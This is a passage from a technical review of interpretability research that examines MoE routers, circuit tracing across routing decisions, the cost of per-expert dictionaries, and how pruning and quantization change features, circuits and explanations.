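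The researchers also did not test whether people can understand the features, or whether the model still predicts text well when the dictionaries replace the experts. Even the best version leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained. Training lasted only 611 updates, and the wide dictionaries might catch up with more. The expert-based runs came from an earlier experiment whose results the researchers already knew, and they had used the evaluation text during development. For now, the result is evidence that expert identity helps a dictionary fit one layer early in training.

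### Routers that resemble their experts

We may also learn something about an input from which expert receives it. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) explain why in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* by examining how training changes the weights. The router's score for expert i is rᵢ · x, where rᵢ is the expert's row in the router's matrix and x is the token's vector. Each of the expert's neurons also begins by computing w · x, where w is the neuron's row of input weights. The gradient of either product with respect to its weights is a multiple of x, so when the router sends a token to the expert, training moves both rᵢ and w along x. If the softmax covers only the selected experts, the prediction loss leaves the other experts' router rows unchanged. Over time, a router row and its expert's input weights become weighted sums of the same token vectors.

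The derivation does not prove that the two sums point the same way, because their weights can differ in size and sign. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular token vectors of length 1, the sums 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂ are also perpendicular. Ahrac and colleagues therefore measured the relationship in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In all three models, the higher the router's score for a selected expert, the larger the values of w · x inside that expert tended to be. The correlation was weaker when they paired routers with the wrong experts.

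They also removed the router's direction from the input of the selected experts in OLMoE, one layer at a time, while keeping the same experts and weights. In 15 of the 16 layers, this raised prediction loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical direction taken from the experts' own input weights. Part of the difference may be due to how much of the vector was removed, because the router selects tokens that tend to have a large component along its direction.

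A load-balancing penalty makes the router rows more alike, because it moves every expert's row along every token's vector. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with about 1 billion parameters that differed only in how they balanced the load. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 in the model that instead adjusted a bias on each expert's score. They conclude that the penalty erodes specialization, but the similarity alone does not establish this, because a component that all rows share does not affect the choice of experts.

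In another test, they replaced the learned router with one that compares each token to a running average of the tokens each expert has received. Perplexity rose only from 15.01 to 15.40. In this model at least, much of routing consists of sending tokens to experts that have received similar ones. An expert's average input would therefore be an easily computed first description of why the router selects it, although the average can be misleading if the expert handles several unrelated topics.

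### Tracing a circuit through a router

If the router's direction for an expert also drives that expert's neurons, one feature in a token's vector can both help select the expert and change what it computes. Current circuit tracing captures the feature's effect on the expert's computation much better than its effect on selection.

The standard method, which Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, *Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026). For a given prompt, the researcher holds attention patterns, normalization factors and the on or off state of each ReLU at their actual values. This makes the model linear around that prompt, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language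 Models* (2026) explains. One feature's effect on another is then the first feature's strength times a fixed weight, and the important effects form an attribution graph.

A router does not fit this scheme well. Suppose a layer selects the two experts with the highest router scores, and experts 1, 2 and 3 score 2.0, 1.00 and 0.95. A softmax over the top two gives expert 2 a weight of 0.27. At full weight, expert 2 would raise a certain word's score by 4 and expert 3 would lower it by 4, while expert 1 has no effect on it. Removing a feature that adds 0.1 to expert 2's router score causes the layer to select expert 3 instead, with a weight of 0.26. The layer's contribution to the word's score then falls from about +1.1 to −1.0, a drop of 2.1.

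An attribution that holds the selection and the weights fixed misses this drop completely, because it measures only the feature's effect inside experts 1 and 2. Letting the weights change but not the selection recovers about 0.08 of the 2.1. Ordinary gradients also miss the effect of switching experts, because a small enough change never swaps an expert unless two scores are exactly tied. The graph can show what the selected experts did with the token but not why the router selected them.

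The example is a bad case because it has a near tie and two experts with opposite effects. Many swaps matter less, because the last expert selected usually has a small weight. But an auditor can't tell from a graph with fixed routing which cases are bad.

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) supports one MoE, gpt-oss-20b, through a cross-layer transcoder. The library's graphs have nodes for features, input tokens, output tokens and reconstruction errors, but none for routing decisions. The transcoder replaces both the router and the experts, so any effect of routing has to appear in its features or in the unexplained error nodes. Reconstruction errors are substantial even without routing. The cross-layer transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained on the dense Qwen3-8B leaves 27 percent of the variance in feed-forward outputs unexplained.

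Other researchers trace circuits between neurons without using a dictionary. *ADAG* (2026) does this by blocking gradients through all feed-forward layers between two neurons. In an MoE, that would also block any effect through the routers in those layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built neuron graphs for 23 short prompts in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. One or two experts had most of the influence among the routed experts in a layer. The average Gini coefficient per layer was 0.92, compared with 0.62 if each neuron's influence had been spread evenly over the token's eight active experts.

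That would make circuits in MoE models easier to read, except that the routed experts had less than half of the total influence in most layers. The shared expert had the rest, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found shared-expert neurons largely polysemantic in the other MoEs they inspected by hand. They suggest that routed experts may matter less in some layers, or that the attribution method may have a problem. One such problem would be missing the effects of expert selection, which would affect only the routed experts.

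A better graph could explain each close routing decision separately. Routers are linear, so researchers can divide the score gap between the last selected expert and the first rejected one among the features in the token's vector, much as RouterInterp does to find the features that favour an expert. They could then remove a feature, let all the routers choose again, and check whether the two experts swap as predicted.

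### Which models have public dictionaries

Most public dictionaries are still for dense models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five collections, and only *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, includes MoEs. It covers every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features per layer, but only at the residual stream. The residual stream combines the outputs of all layers up to that point, so an SAE's features there are even harder to attribute to individual experts than those of an SAE on a single layer's summed output.

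Neuronpedia, a platform that hosts SAEs and similar tools, has residual-stream SAEs with about 131,000 features for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which also has the transcoder in *circuit-tracer*. Neuronpedia also lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three Gemma 4 models, but not the Gemma 4 MoE that Bistras and Johnson studied. The largest MoE with public SAEs seems to be the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Goodfire, the interpretability company that published *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, released two SAEs for it.

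Developers can train SAEs on still larger models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. The activations recorded for 3 billion tokens at a single layer took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Recording them would take about six hours on ten machines with eight graphics processors each.

### What it costs to cover every expert

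Training a separate dictionary for each expert takes more text, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. With 8 of 128 experts selected per token, each expert received an average of about 625,000 of Bistras and Johnson's 10 million tokens. Doubling the number of experts doubles the text needed, unless the number selected per token also doubles.

The table estimates the resources needed for one layer of Gemma 4 and one of Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 routed experts, whose outputs have 3,584 entries each. The estimates assume 50 million tokens for the average expert, 512 features per expert, and two bytes per number without compression.

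| Cost for one layer | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text needed | 800 million tokens | 2.8 billion tokens |
| Storage for the experts' separate outputs | 36 terabytes | 321 terabytes |
| Weights in the dictionaries | 0.37 billion | 3.3 billion |

The amount of text is manageable, since Goodfire recorded slightly more in one run, but experts that the router rarely selects would need more text than average. Storage is a bigger problem, because each token produces 8 or 16 separate outputs instead of one sum. Saving only the experts' shared input and rerunning the experts during training would reduce the storage needed for Kimi K3 to about 20 terabytes, but would require more computation.

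The dictionaries are also large. Covering all 30 layers of Gemma 4 would take about 11 billion weights, compared with 25 billion in the model. Training the separate, expert-based dictionaries took 10 to 16 percent more processor time than training the wide control, even though they scored far fewer features for each token.

Someone would then have to label nearly 2 million features. Some would probably be duplicates, because several experts may use the same feature and each dictionary has to learn it separately. The routed experts have only about 2.7 million neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski make a similar comparison for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where one layer has 131,584 neurons and a typical transcoder would have 262,144 features. Their transcoder for that layer had features matching only about a quarter of the neurons, so starting with the neurons may make more sense for MoE models.

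## Pruning a trained model and re-examining its features

Pruning allows a cleaner comparison than the one between MoE and dense models, because researchers can examine the same model before and after the change. They can test whether pruning makes the model easier to interpret, and whether labels, dictionaries and circuits made for the original still work afterwards. These questions need separate evidence, because an SAE trained on the original model might fail on the pruned model even when a new one would explain it well, or might keep working even when the pruned model is no easier to understand.

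### Three ways to choose which weights to remove

Magnitude pruning, the simple rule of removing the weights closest to zero, ignores the inputs they multiply. This works badly in large language models, where a few entries of the hidden vectors can be about 100 times as large as the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore introduced Wanda, which scores each weight as

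Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j across a small sample of text. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output separately.

Suppose a neuron computes 0.1x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ is usually about 50 and x₂ about 1. The small weight contributes 5 to the total of 5.8, and the large weight contributes 0.8. Magnitude pruning would remove the small weight and leave 0.8, while Wanda would remove the large one and leave 5.

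SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each removal. For each layer, it looks for which weights to set to zero and what values to give the rest so that the layer's output stays as close as possible to the original. For example, if x₂ is always one-fiftieth of x₁, raising the small weight from 0.1 to 0.116 brings the total back to 5.8.

When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B without retraining, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60.0 percent to 46.9 with magnitude pruning, 54.2 with Wanda and 54.9 with SparseGPT. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 lost about 6 points with magnitude pruning and almost nothing with the other two. In these tests all three methods removed individual weights, so the pruned models had as many neurons as before.

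### Interpretable units in image classifiers

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) is an early direct test of whether pruning affects interpretability. Removing unnecessary weights might reveal a simpler function, force the network to pack concepts together, or make no difference.

They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and images in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each of 2,048 units near the end of the network, they marked the image areas where the unit was most active and compared them with the labelled areas. They counted a unit as interpretable if its overlap with one concept (the area in both divided by the area in either) was above 5 percent, a generous threshold.

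The number of interpretable units stayed level until pruning had removed about 83 percent of the weights, and hardly fell until it had removed more than 90 percent. Accuracy began to drop at about the same point. By this measure, pruning neither reduced nor improved interpretability.

Pruning changed what the units responded to more than it changed how many were interpretable. After pruning removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 percent of those still responded to the same concept. Only a little over half of the original network's labels were therefore still correct.

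After each round of pruning, Frankle and Bau reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network. The experiment therefore shows that a network with few weights can learn as many interpretable units as an unpruned one. It is weaker evidence about the usual practice with large language models, where engineers prune the finished model and retrain it briefly or not at all.

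*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) also found no significant relationship between pruning and interpretability in GoogLeNet, another image classifier. Some networks with extremely low accuracy still scored high on interpretability, so units can look meaningful even when the network no longer classifies images accurately.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* They reported that removing 15 percent of the weights from ResNet18 and 25.8 percent from ResNet50 reached "sweet spots", where both accuracy and interpretability improved. Of the two image transformers, Swin had only a partial sweet spot and ViT-B-32 had none.

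Cassano and colleagues measured interpretability with attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. A map scored well if its highlights fell on the object in the image. This does not test whether any part of the network has a clear meaning. An accurate map would also score badly if the network relied on the background. The study compared many levels of pruning on several measures, so a few joint improvements could be due to chance.

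### Modular weights without simpler decisions

These studies examined single units or whole predictions, so they could have missed a change in how many parts of the model a decision depends on. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, measured that number in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights with the pruning method Wanda, then finetuned the model to recover accuracy. Finetuning alone can change a model's internals, so Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy.

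For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang searched for a small circuit that could reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belonged to the class. Zhang held all nodes outside the circuit at their average activity. To make the comparison fair, Zhang trimmed every circuit to the same level of agreement with its own model's decisions.

| Measure | Original | Finetuned only | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
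|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Share of nodes in an average circuit | 15.0% | 0.24 points above the original | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| How well important neurons separate a class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

Modularity here measures how much more cleanly the connections divide into groups than they would after random shuffling. Pruning doubled modularity and then nearly doubled it again, yet the circuits became slightly larger. The pruned circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. A circuit with 15 percent of the model's 74,160 nodes has about 11,000 nodes, far too many for a person to go through.

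The circuits captured much of what each class depended on. Zhang removed 70 percent of the weights without finetuning, then restored the ones inside a class's original circuit. Restoring them undid 93 percent of the damage to the model's confidence in the correct classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42 percent.

Pruned models are more fragile, which could make their circuits look larger than they are. Fixing a random 10 percent of nodes at their average activity left the original model with 76 percent of its accuracy, but left the 90-percent-pruned models with only 1 or 2 percent. Still, no version of the test found smaller circuits in the pruned models. When Zhang used activity from other images instead of averages, one 70-percent-pruned model still had larger circuits than the original, and a 90-percent-pruned one showed no clear difference.

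Finetuning alone made neurons worse at separating classes, and pruning recovered part of that loss. Without the finetuned copy for comparison, pruning would seem to have caused the drop in neuron scores between the original and the 70-percent-pruned model.

The evidence suggests that pruning image classifiers leaves their features about as clear as before, rather than clearer, at least until it damages accuracy. By contrast, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that language models trained with sparse weights had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models. Zhang suggests that training can organize a computation around sparse connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that dense training has already organized.

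### Which dictionary features survive

In language models, researchers have mostly asked whether a pruned model keeps its features. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with magnitude pruning and Wanda. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of each original model and separate SAEs on the same layer of each pruned version.

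They then compared the directions in the two dictionaries. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table gives the share of features that survived, along with the pruned models' perplexity. Before pruning, perplexity was 64 for Gemma 3, 410 for Gemma 2 and 18 for Llama. The Gemma 2 figure is unusually high, possibly because the researchers used short passages.

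| Model and share of weights removed | Survival, magnitude | Survival, Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 20% | 73.2% | 83.9% | 94 | 286 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 60% | 1.2% | 17.3% | Over 1 million | 110,751 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 21.3% | 79.4% | 2,359 | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 2,583 | 53 |

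More features survived Wanda than magnitude pruning in every case. But in Gemma 3, Wanda hurt predictions more than magnitude pruning did at 20 and 30 percent sparsity, so keeping more features does not necessarily make the model predict better.

Borobia and colleagues were most surprised that rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones. They divided the features of each original model into five equal groups by how often each feature was active. When magnitude pruning removed 30 percent of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0 percent of the rarest group survived, compared with 14.6 percent of the most frequent group. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell with every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. The pattern also appeared in the least damaged model they tested, Llama with 30 percent of its weights removed by Wanda. Its perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9, and survival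 was 95.7 percent for the rarest group and 56.5 percent for the most frequent.

They suggest that pruning is more likely to disturb frequent features because these depend on weights that many features share, while rare features use more separate weights.

### The problem of the shared starting point

These survival rates are hard to trust because even two SAEs trained on the same model can have few features in common. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starting weights, only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of the features matched. Yet the SAEs for an original model and its pruned version often matched on more than half. The researchers think this gap suggests that their survival rates reflect real effects of pruning.

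However, when comparing the original and pruned models, they trained both SAEs with the same random seed, so the two SAEs probably began with identical directions. That would explain why SAEs trained on different models agreed far better than SAEs trained on the same model. It could also explain the advantage of rare features. In this kind of SAE, training changes a feature's direction mainly when the feature is active, so a rare feature may stay close to where it started. Its counterpart in the other SAE would too, so the two would match regardless of how pruning had changed the model.

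A simple check would be to compare the original model's SAE with an SAE trained on the pruned model from a different seed. Researchers could also measure how far each surviving feature had moved from its starting direction. Until someone runs these checks, the finding about rare features is weak evidence that a rare, safety-relevant feature will survive pruning.

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features have more influence on the output. They took the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, removed them one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the original Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 nats for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst. The difference was at most 1.2 percent in each of the six models they tested. They conclude that survival does not predict causal importance.

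The experiment may have been unable to detect a difference. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. They seem to have compared the result with the untouched model, so the measured change would also include the effect of everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. In Gemma 3, the SAE left about 37 percent of the variance unexplained. That error would be the same whichever feature they removed, and could easily hide the effect of a single feature. Subtracting the effect of substituting the complete reconstruction would give a clearer answer.

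After Wanda removed 60 percent of Gemma 3's weights, the model could no longer predict text. New SAEs left 24 percent of the variance unexplained in this pruned model, compared with 37 percent in the original, but that drop may not mean that pruning makes activations simpler. In the lightly pruned Llama, the unexplained share rose slightly, from 35.6 to 37.3 percent.

### Perturbation energy

In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) applied the original model's SAE to the pruned model, which avoided having to match two dictionaries. They first derived a limit on how much pruning could worsen the SAE's reconstruction of activations.

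Suppose a layer turns an input z into Wz, and pruning changes its weights by ΔW. The layer's output then changes by ΔWz. Perturbation energy, ε², is the average squared length of that change:

ε² = E‖ΔWz‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

E is the average over tokens, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix Σ is the average of zzᵀ, which records how large each input tends to be and how the inputs vary together. A change to a weight therefore matters more if its input is large.

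In the two-weight example, removing the small weight gives a perturbation energy of 5² = 25, and removing the large one gives 0.8² = 0.64. Magnitude pruning ignores Σ and compares only the squared weights, 0.01 and 0.64. Wanda uses the diagonal of Σ, so it compares 25 with 0.64, but it ignores how inputs vary together. If the two inputs always rise and fall together, removing both weights gives an energy of 5.8² = 33.64, but Wanda's scores add up to only 25.64. SparseGPT uses all of Σ, so it comes closest of the three to minimizing ε².

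The limit on the SAE's error can be written as

√(error after pruning) ≤ √(error before pruning) + (1 + L)ε

where each error is an average squared distance and L is the largest distance the SAE's output can move when its input moves by 1. If pruning moves an activation by a distance d, the vector to be reconstructed moves by d and the SAE's reconstruction moves by at most Ld. The gap between them can therefore grow by at most (1 + L)d.

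This is only an upper limit, so a method with lower perturbation energy does not necessarily do less damage. The derivation also assumes that the SAE has no sudden jumps, but the features of the Gemma SAEs in the main experiment switch on abruptly at a threshold. The formula is therefore not guaranteed to hold for those SAEs, though it is still a useful explanation of why magnitude pruning is harmful.

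### Four ways an old dictionary can fail

Gupte and colleagues tested SAEs on four models after removing half of the weights. Their tests cover four kinds of failure:

- The SAE may no longer reconstruct the activations well.
- A feature may stop responding to some of its examples because a narrower feature has taken them over. For example, a feature for words that start with S may miss "short".
- Removing features may no longer have the intended effect. If a classifier guesses people's professions from their gender, removing the gender features should stop it from doing so.
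- Removing features may affect the wrong concepts. Without the features for book reviews, a classifier should get worse at recognizing book reviews but not reviews of electronics.

Averaged over all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, explained variance fell from 88 percent to 79 percent with magnitude pruning, 86 percent with Wanda and 85 percent with SparseGPT. The score for removing the gender shortcut and similar biases fell by 36, 12 and 19 percent, respectively. The score for affecting only the intended concept fell by 71 percent with magnitude pruning and by 27 or 28 percent with the other two. Takeovers by narrower features changed little on average.

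Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE's features remain as useful after pruning. With Wanda, inserting the SAE's reconstruction preserved the model's predictions as well as before pruning, but interventions on the SAE's features were noticeably less selective.

Perturbation energy was roughly twice as high with magnitude pruning as with Wanda or SparseGPT, which explained the difference between magnitude pruning and the other two methods. It did not explain the difference between Wanda and SparseGPT, because Wanda preserved the SAEs better on most measures in Gemma 2 2B even though SparseGPT had lower energy in every group of layers.

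### Why the middle layers are sensitive

Gupte and colleagues report that pruning harmed SAEs most in the middle layers, averaged over methods and measures. The bias-removal score shows this clearly:

| Layers of Gemma 2 2B | Energy: magnitude, Wanda, SparseGPT | Fall in bias-removal score: magnitude, Wanda, SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Early (0–8) | 57, 32, 27 | 34%, 13%, 22% |
| Middle (9–17) | 47, 21, 21 | 57%, 21%, 31% |
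| Late (18–25) | 54, 26, 25 | 18%, 4%, 7% |

The middle layers had the lowest perturbation energy but the largest drops in score. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream, which carries errors forward from earlier layers. A layer's perturbation energy measures only the change introduced at that layer, while an SAE on the residual stream receives the changes from all the layers before it.

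Accumulated errors cannot be the whole explanation, because late layers should then do even worse. Gupte and colleagues suggest that late layers depend less on what earlier layers compute, but have no formal account of this. The pattern also depends on the measure, since with magnitude pruning, explained variance fell more in late layers than in middle ones.

They used the finding to prune unevenly, removing 20 percent of the weights in early layers and up to 60 percent from the middle onward. At the same average pruning level, perplexity fell from 212 to 148 for Wanda and from 141 to 98 for SparseGPT. The comparison covered only perplexity, so it does not show that SAEs also work better on the unevenly pruned model.

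### What the language-model studies can answer

These experiments mainly test whether existing interpretability tools still work after pruning. An existing SAE can often still reconstruct the activations of a model pruned with Wanda or SparseGPT, but researchers need to test its features again before using them for interventions. Borobia and colleagues went further and recommended continuing to use existing SAEs on models pruned with Wanda. Their strongest example was Gemma 3 with half its weights removed, where an existing SAE left only 2.4 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1 percent before pruning. But pruning had also raised the model's perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, so it had little useful behaviour left to explain.

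Retraining the SAE does not necessarily solve the problem. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compares old and new SAEs in one layer of Gemma 2 2B after Wanda had removed half of the weights. In the residual stream, the old SAE explained 87 percent of the variance and the new one 88 percent. At the feed-forward output, the old SAE explained 63 percent and the new one 75 percent. However, the old SAE at the feed-forward output was much better for changing one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing others. It scored 0.55 for a city's country, and the new SAE scored 0.19. The new SAEs may have been less well trained.

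It is not yet known whether pruning makes language models easier to interpret or leaves their interpretability unchanged. Neither 2026 SAE study had people or language models label the features before and after pruning. Both studies also used dense models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they provide no direct evidence about pruning the weights inside an MoE model's experts.

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) pruned GPT-2 and re-examined a well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Ana and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to" with the other person's name, in this case "Ana". Pruning half or more of the attention heads by magnitude removed the ones that write the answer, and the model did little better than chance.

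Removing 30 percent of the feed-forward neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads in place. But the heads that normally favour the correct name now favoured the wrong one, and the model was right only 17.7 percent of the time. Its perplexity was 74.6, much better than the 140.1 of a model with randomly pruned heads. Someone who checked only the perplexity and whether the heads were still there could easily conclude that the old explanation still held.

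## Quantizing a trained model and re-examining its internals

As with pruning, findings about the original model may not hold after quantization. Developers often serve language models with 4-bit weights, while researchers usually build their dictionaries, probes and circuit diagrams on the 16-bit originals.

### Rounding to 8, 4 and 2 bits

The simplest method uses one step size for all the weights that lead into a neuron:

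Δ = (largest absolute weight) / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

Here b is the number of bits. This gives 127 steps on each side of zero at 8 bits, 7 at 4 bits and only 1 at 2 bits. Suppose a neuron has four input weights:

| Original weight | 8 bits (Δ ≈ 0.0055) | 4 bits (Δ = 0.1) | 2 bits (Δ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.31 | 0.309 | 0.3 | 0 |
| −0.12 | −0.121 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |

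If the first input is 0 and the others are 1, the weighted sum is 0.23 in the original. It stays at about 0.23 with 8 bits, falls to 0.20 with 4 bits and becomes 0 with 2 bits.

Practical methods do more than round each weight to the nearest available value. GPTQ adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to compensate for each rounding error, much as SparseGPT does for pruning. AWQ protects weights that multiply unusually large activations. Both are post-training quantization methods, which engineers apply to a finished model.

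In quantization-aware training, the model learns with rounded values. BitNet models, for example, restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, which takes about 1.58 bits per weight. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) explains that training keeps a precise master copy of every weight and rounds it whenever the model runs. Training then updates the master copy as if no rounding had happened, so small updates accumulate until the rounded value changes. Models rounded to 2 bits after training usually stop working, but very low precision does much less harm when the rest of the network can adapt to the rounding during training. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) reports a perplexity of 7.72 for LLaMA-2 7B with both weights and activations at 2 bits.

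### Stable averages at 4 and 8 bits

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of five language models on five tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions and detecting toxic comments. Confidence, measured as the average probability a model gave to its chosen answer, usually changed little, but it fell by 13 percent for 4-bit Llama-2-7B on toxic comments and by 10 percent for 4-bit Mistral-7B on a commonsense test. Calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, improved in some cases and worsened in others.

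*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi et al., 2026) also found that lowering a model's precision does not necessarily make its confidence less reliable. In tests of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, uncertainty estimates were most reliable in medium-sized models at 4 bits.

Singh and Sajjad then counted dead neurons, whose activity stays within 0.1 of zero on every input in a dataset, or at exactly zero for OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU. In OPT-6.7B's first layer, 23.35 percent of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43 percent at 4 bits. Llama-2, Mistral and the two Qwen models had almost none at any precision. Phi-2 had more pairs of highly correlated neurons at full precision than after quantization, and Llama-2 showed only a minor difference. Singh and Sajjad had expected quantization to make neurons more alike, because different values can round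 to the same number.

These counts could easily stay the same even if the neurons changed. A ReLU neuron that is silent on a whole dataset often has an input well below zero, so a small quantization error rarely activates it. The total also doesn't show whether an active neuron still responds to the same things. The study is therefore good evidence against a general breakdown at 4 bits, but it only weakly supports the claim that old neuron labels remain correct.

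### Fading signals and broken computation

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined individual facts instead of averages. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B and three other models with GPTQ and gave them prompts such as "The capital of [X] is". The original Llama answered 7,777 prompts correctly. The 4-bit version got 2,116 of those wrong, and the 2-bit version could not recall facts at all.

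The researchers distinguish two kinds of failure. In signal degradation, the model still performs the right steps, but accumulated errors weaken the result. In computation collapse, the steps themselves stop working. The table compares the two versions on the facts that the 4-bit model lost.

| Test | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Does the logit lens show the right answer emerging in later layers? | Yes, but more weakly | No |
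| Does inserting the original model's activations at the subject's last token help? | Yes, in early layers | Hardly at all |
| Overlap with the original's most active 1% of neurons | High | About 0.1 |
| Cosine similarity of feed-forward outputs to the original's | About 0.8 | Near 0 |
| Overlap of the error with the original's main activation directions | About 0.3 | About 0.8 |

The second test uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run or model into another. Patching succeeded in the 4-bit model, which shows that the later layers can still use a clean signal. Ablation results are consistent with this, since zeroing activations did the most damage at the same token positions and layers in the 4-bit model as in the original. The 2-bit model, however, had no clear critical positions.

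At 4 bits, repairs worked without retraining. Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits recovered 68 percent of the lost facts, and amplifying the output of the most confident layer raised that to 75 percent. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose facts that the 4-bit model had missed, and almost any small change would recover some of them. Similar repairs failed at 2 bits. Rounding only the first two layers to 2 bits, with the other 30 at full precision, left Llama correct on 42 percent of the facts that the fully 4-bit version still got right.

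Gradual loss affects some knowledge more than others. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, quantized activations instead of weights to 4 bits. With the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent, but accuracy on factual questions fell by 10 to 23 percent. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the three other models knew as one that all of them knew. Random noise of the same size removed the same kind of facts, so rare knowledge seems generally fragile.

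They also traced how quantization damaged retrieval, the ability to find information earlier in a prompt. The damage passed through a few dozen attention heads, and no single head accounted for it. Keeping those heads at 8 bits did not repair the damage, so knowing which heads were involved was not enough to protect retrieval.

### Explanations before and after quantization

A quantized model may give the same answer as the original but rely on different parts of the input. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) tested this with five image classifiers on two tasks, telling pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles. The study compared heatmaps of the important image regions before and after quantization. Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the last convolutional layer. LIME hides random parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction.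 The table gives the correlation with the original heatmap, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Classifier | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

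EfficientNet-B0 kept competitive accuracy at 8 bits, yet its LIME heatmaps had little in common with the original model's. LIME itself could cause part of this difference, since repeated runs on the same model can give different heatmaps. DenseNet's scores suggest this noise was small for at least that network. The results depend strongly on architecture, and the study did not include transformers, so they are weak evidence of how much quantization would change a language model's reasons.

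Language models can also explain their answers in words. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, quantized with GPTQ, AWQ and a third method. The models explained their answers in two ways, by justifying them and by making a minimal edit to the input that should change them.

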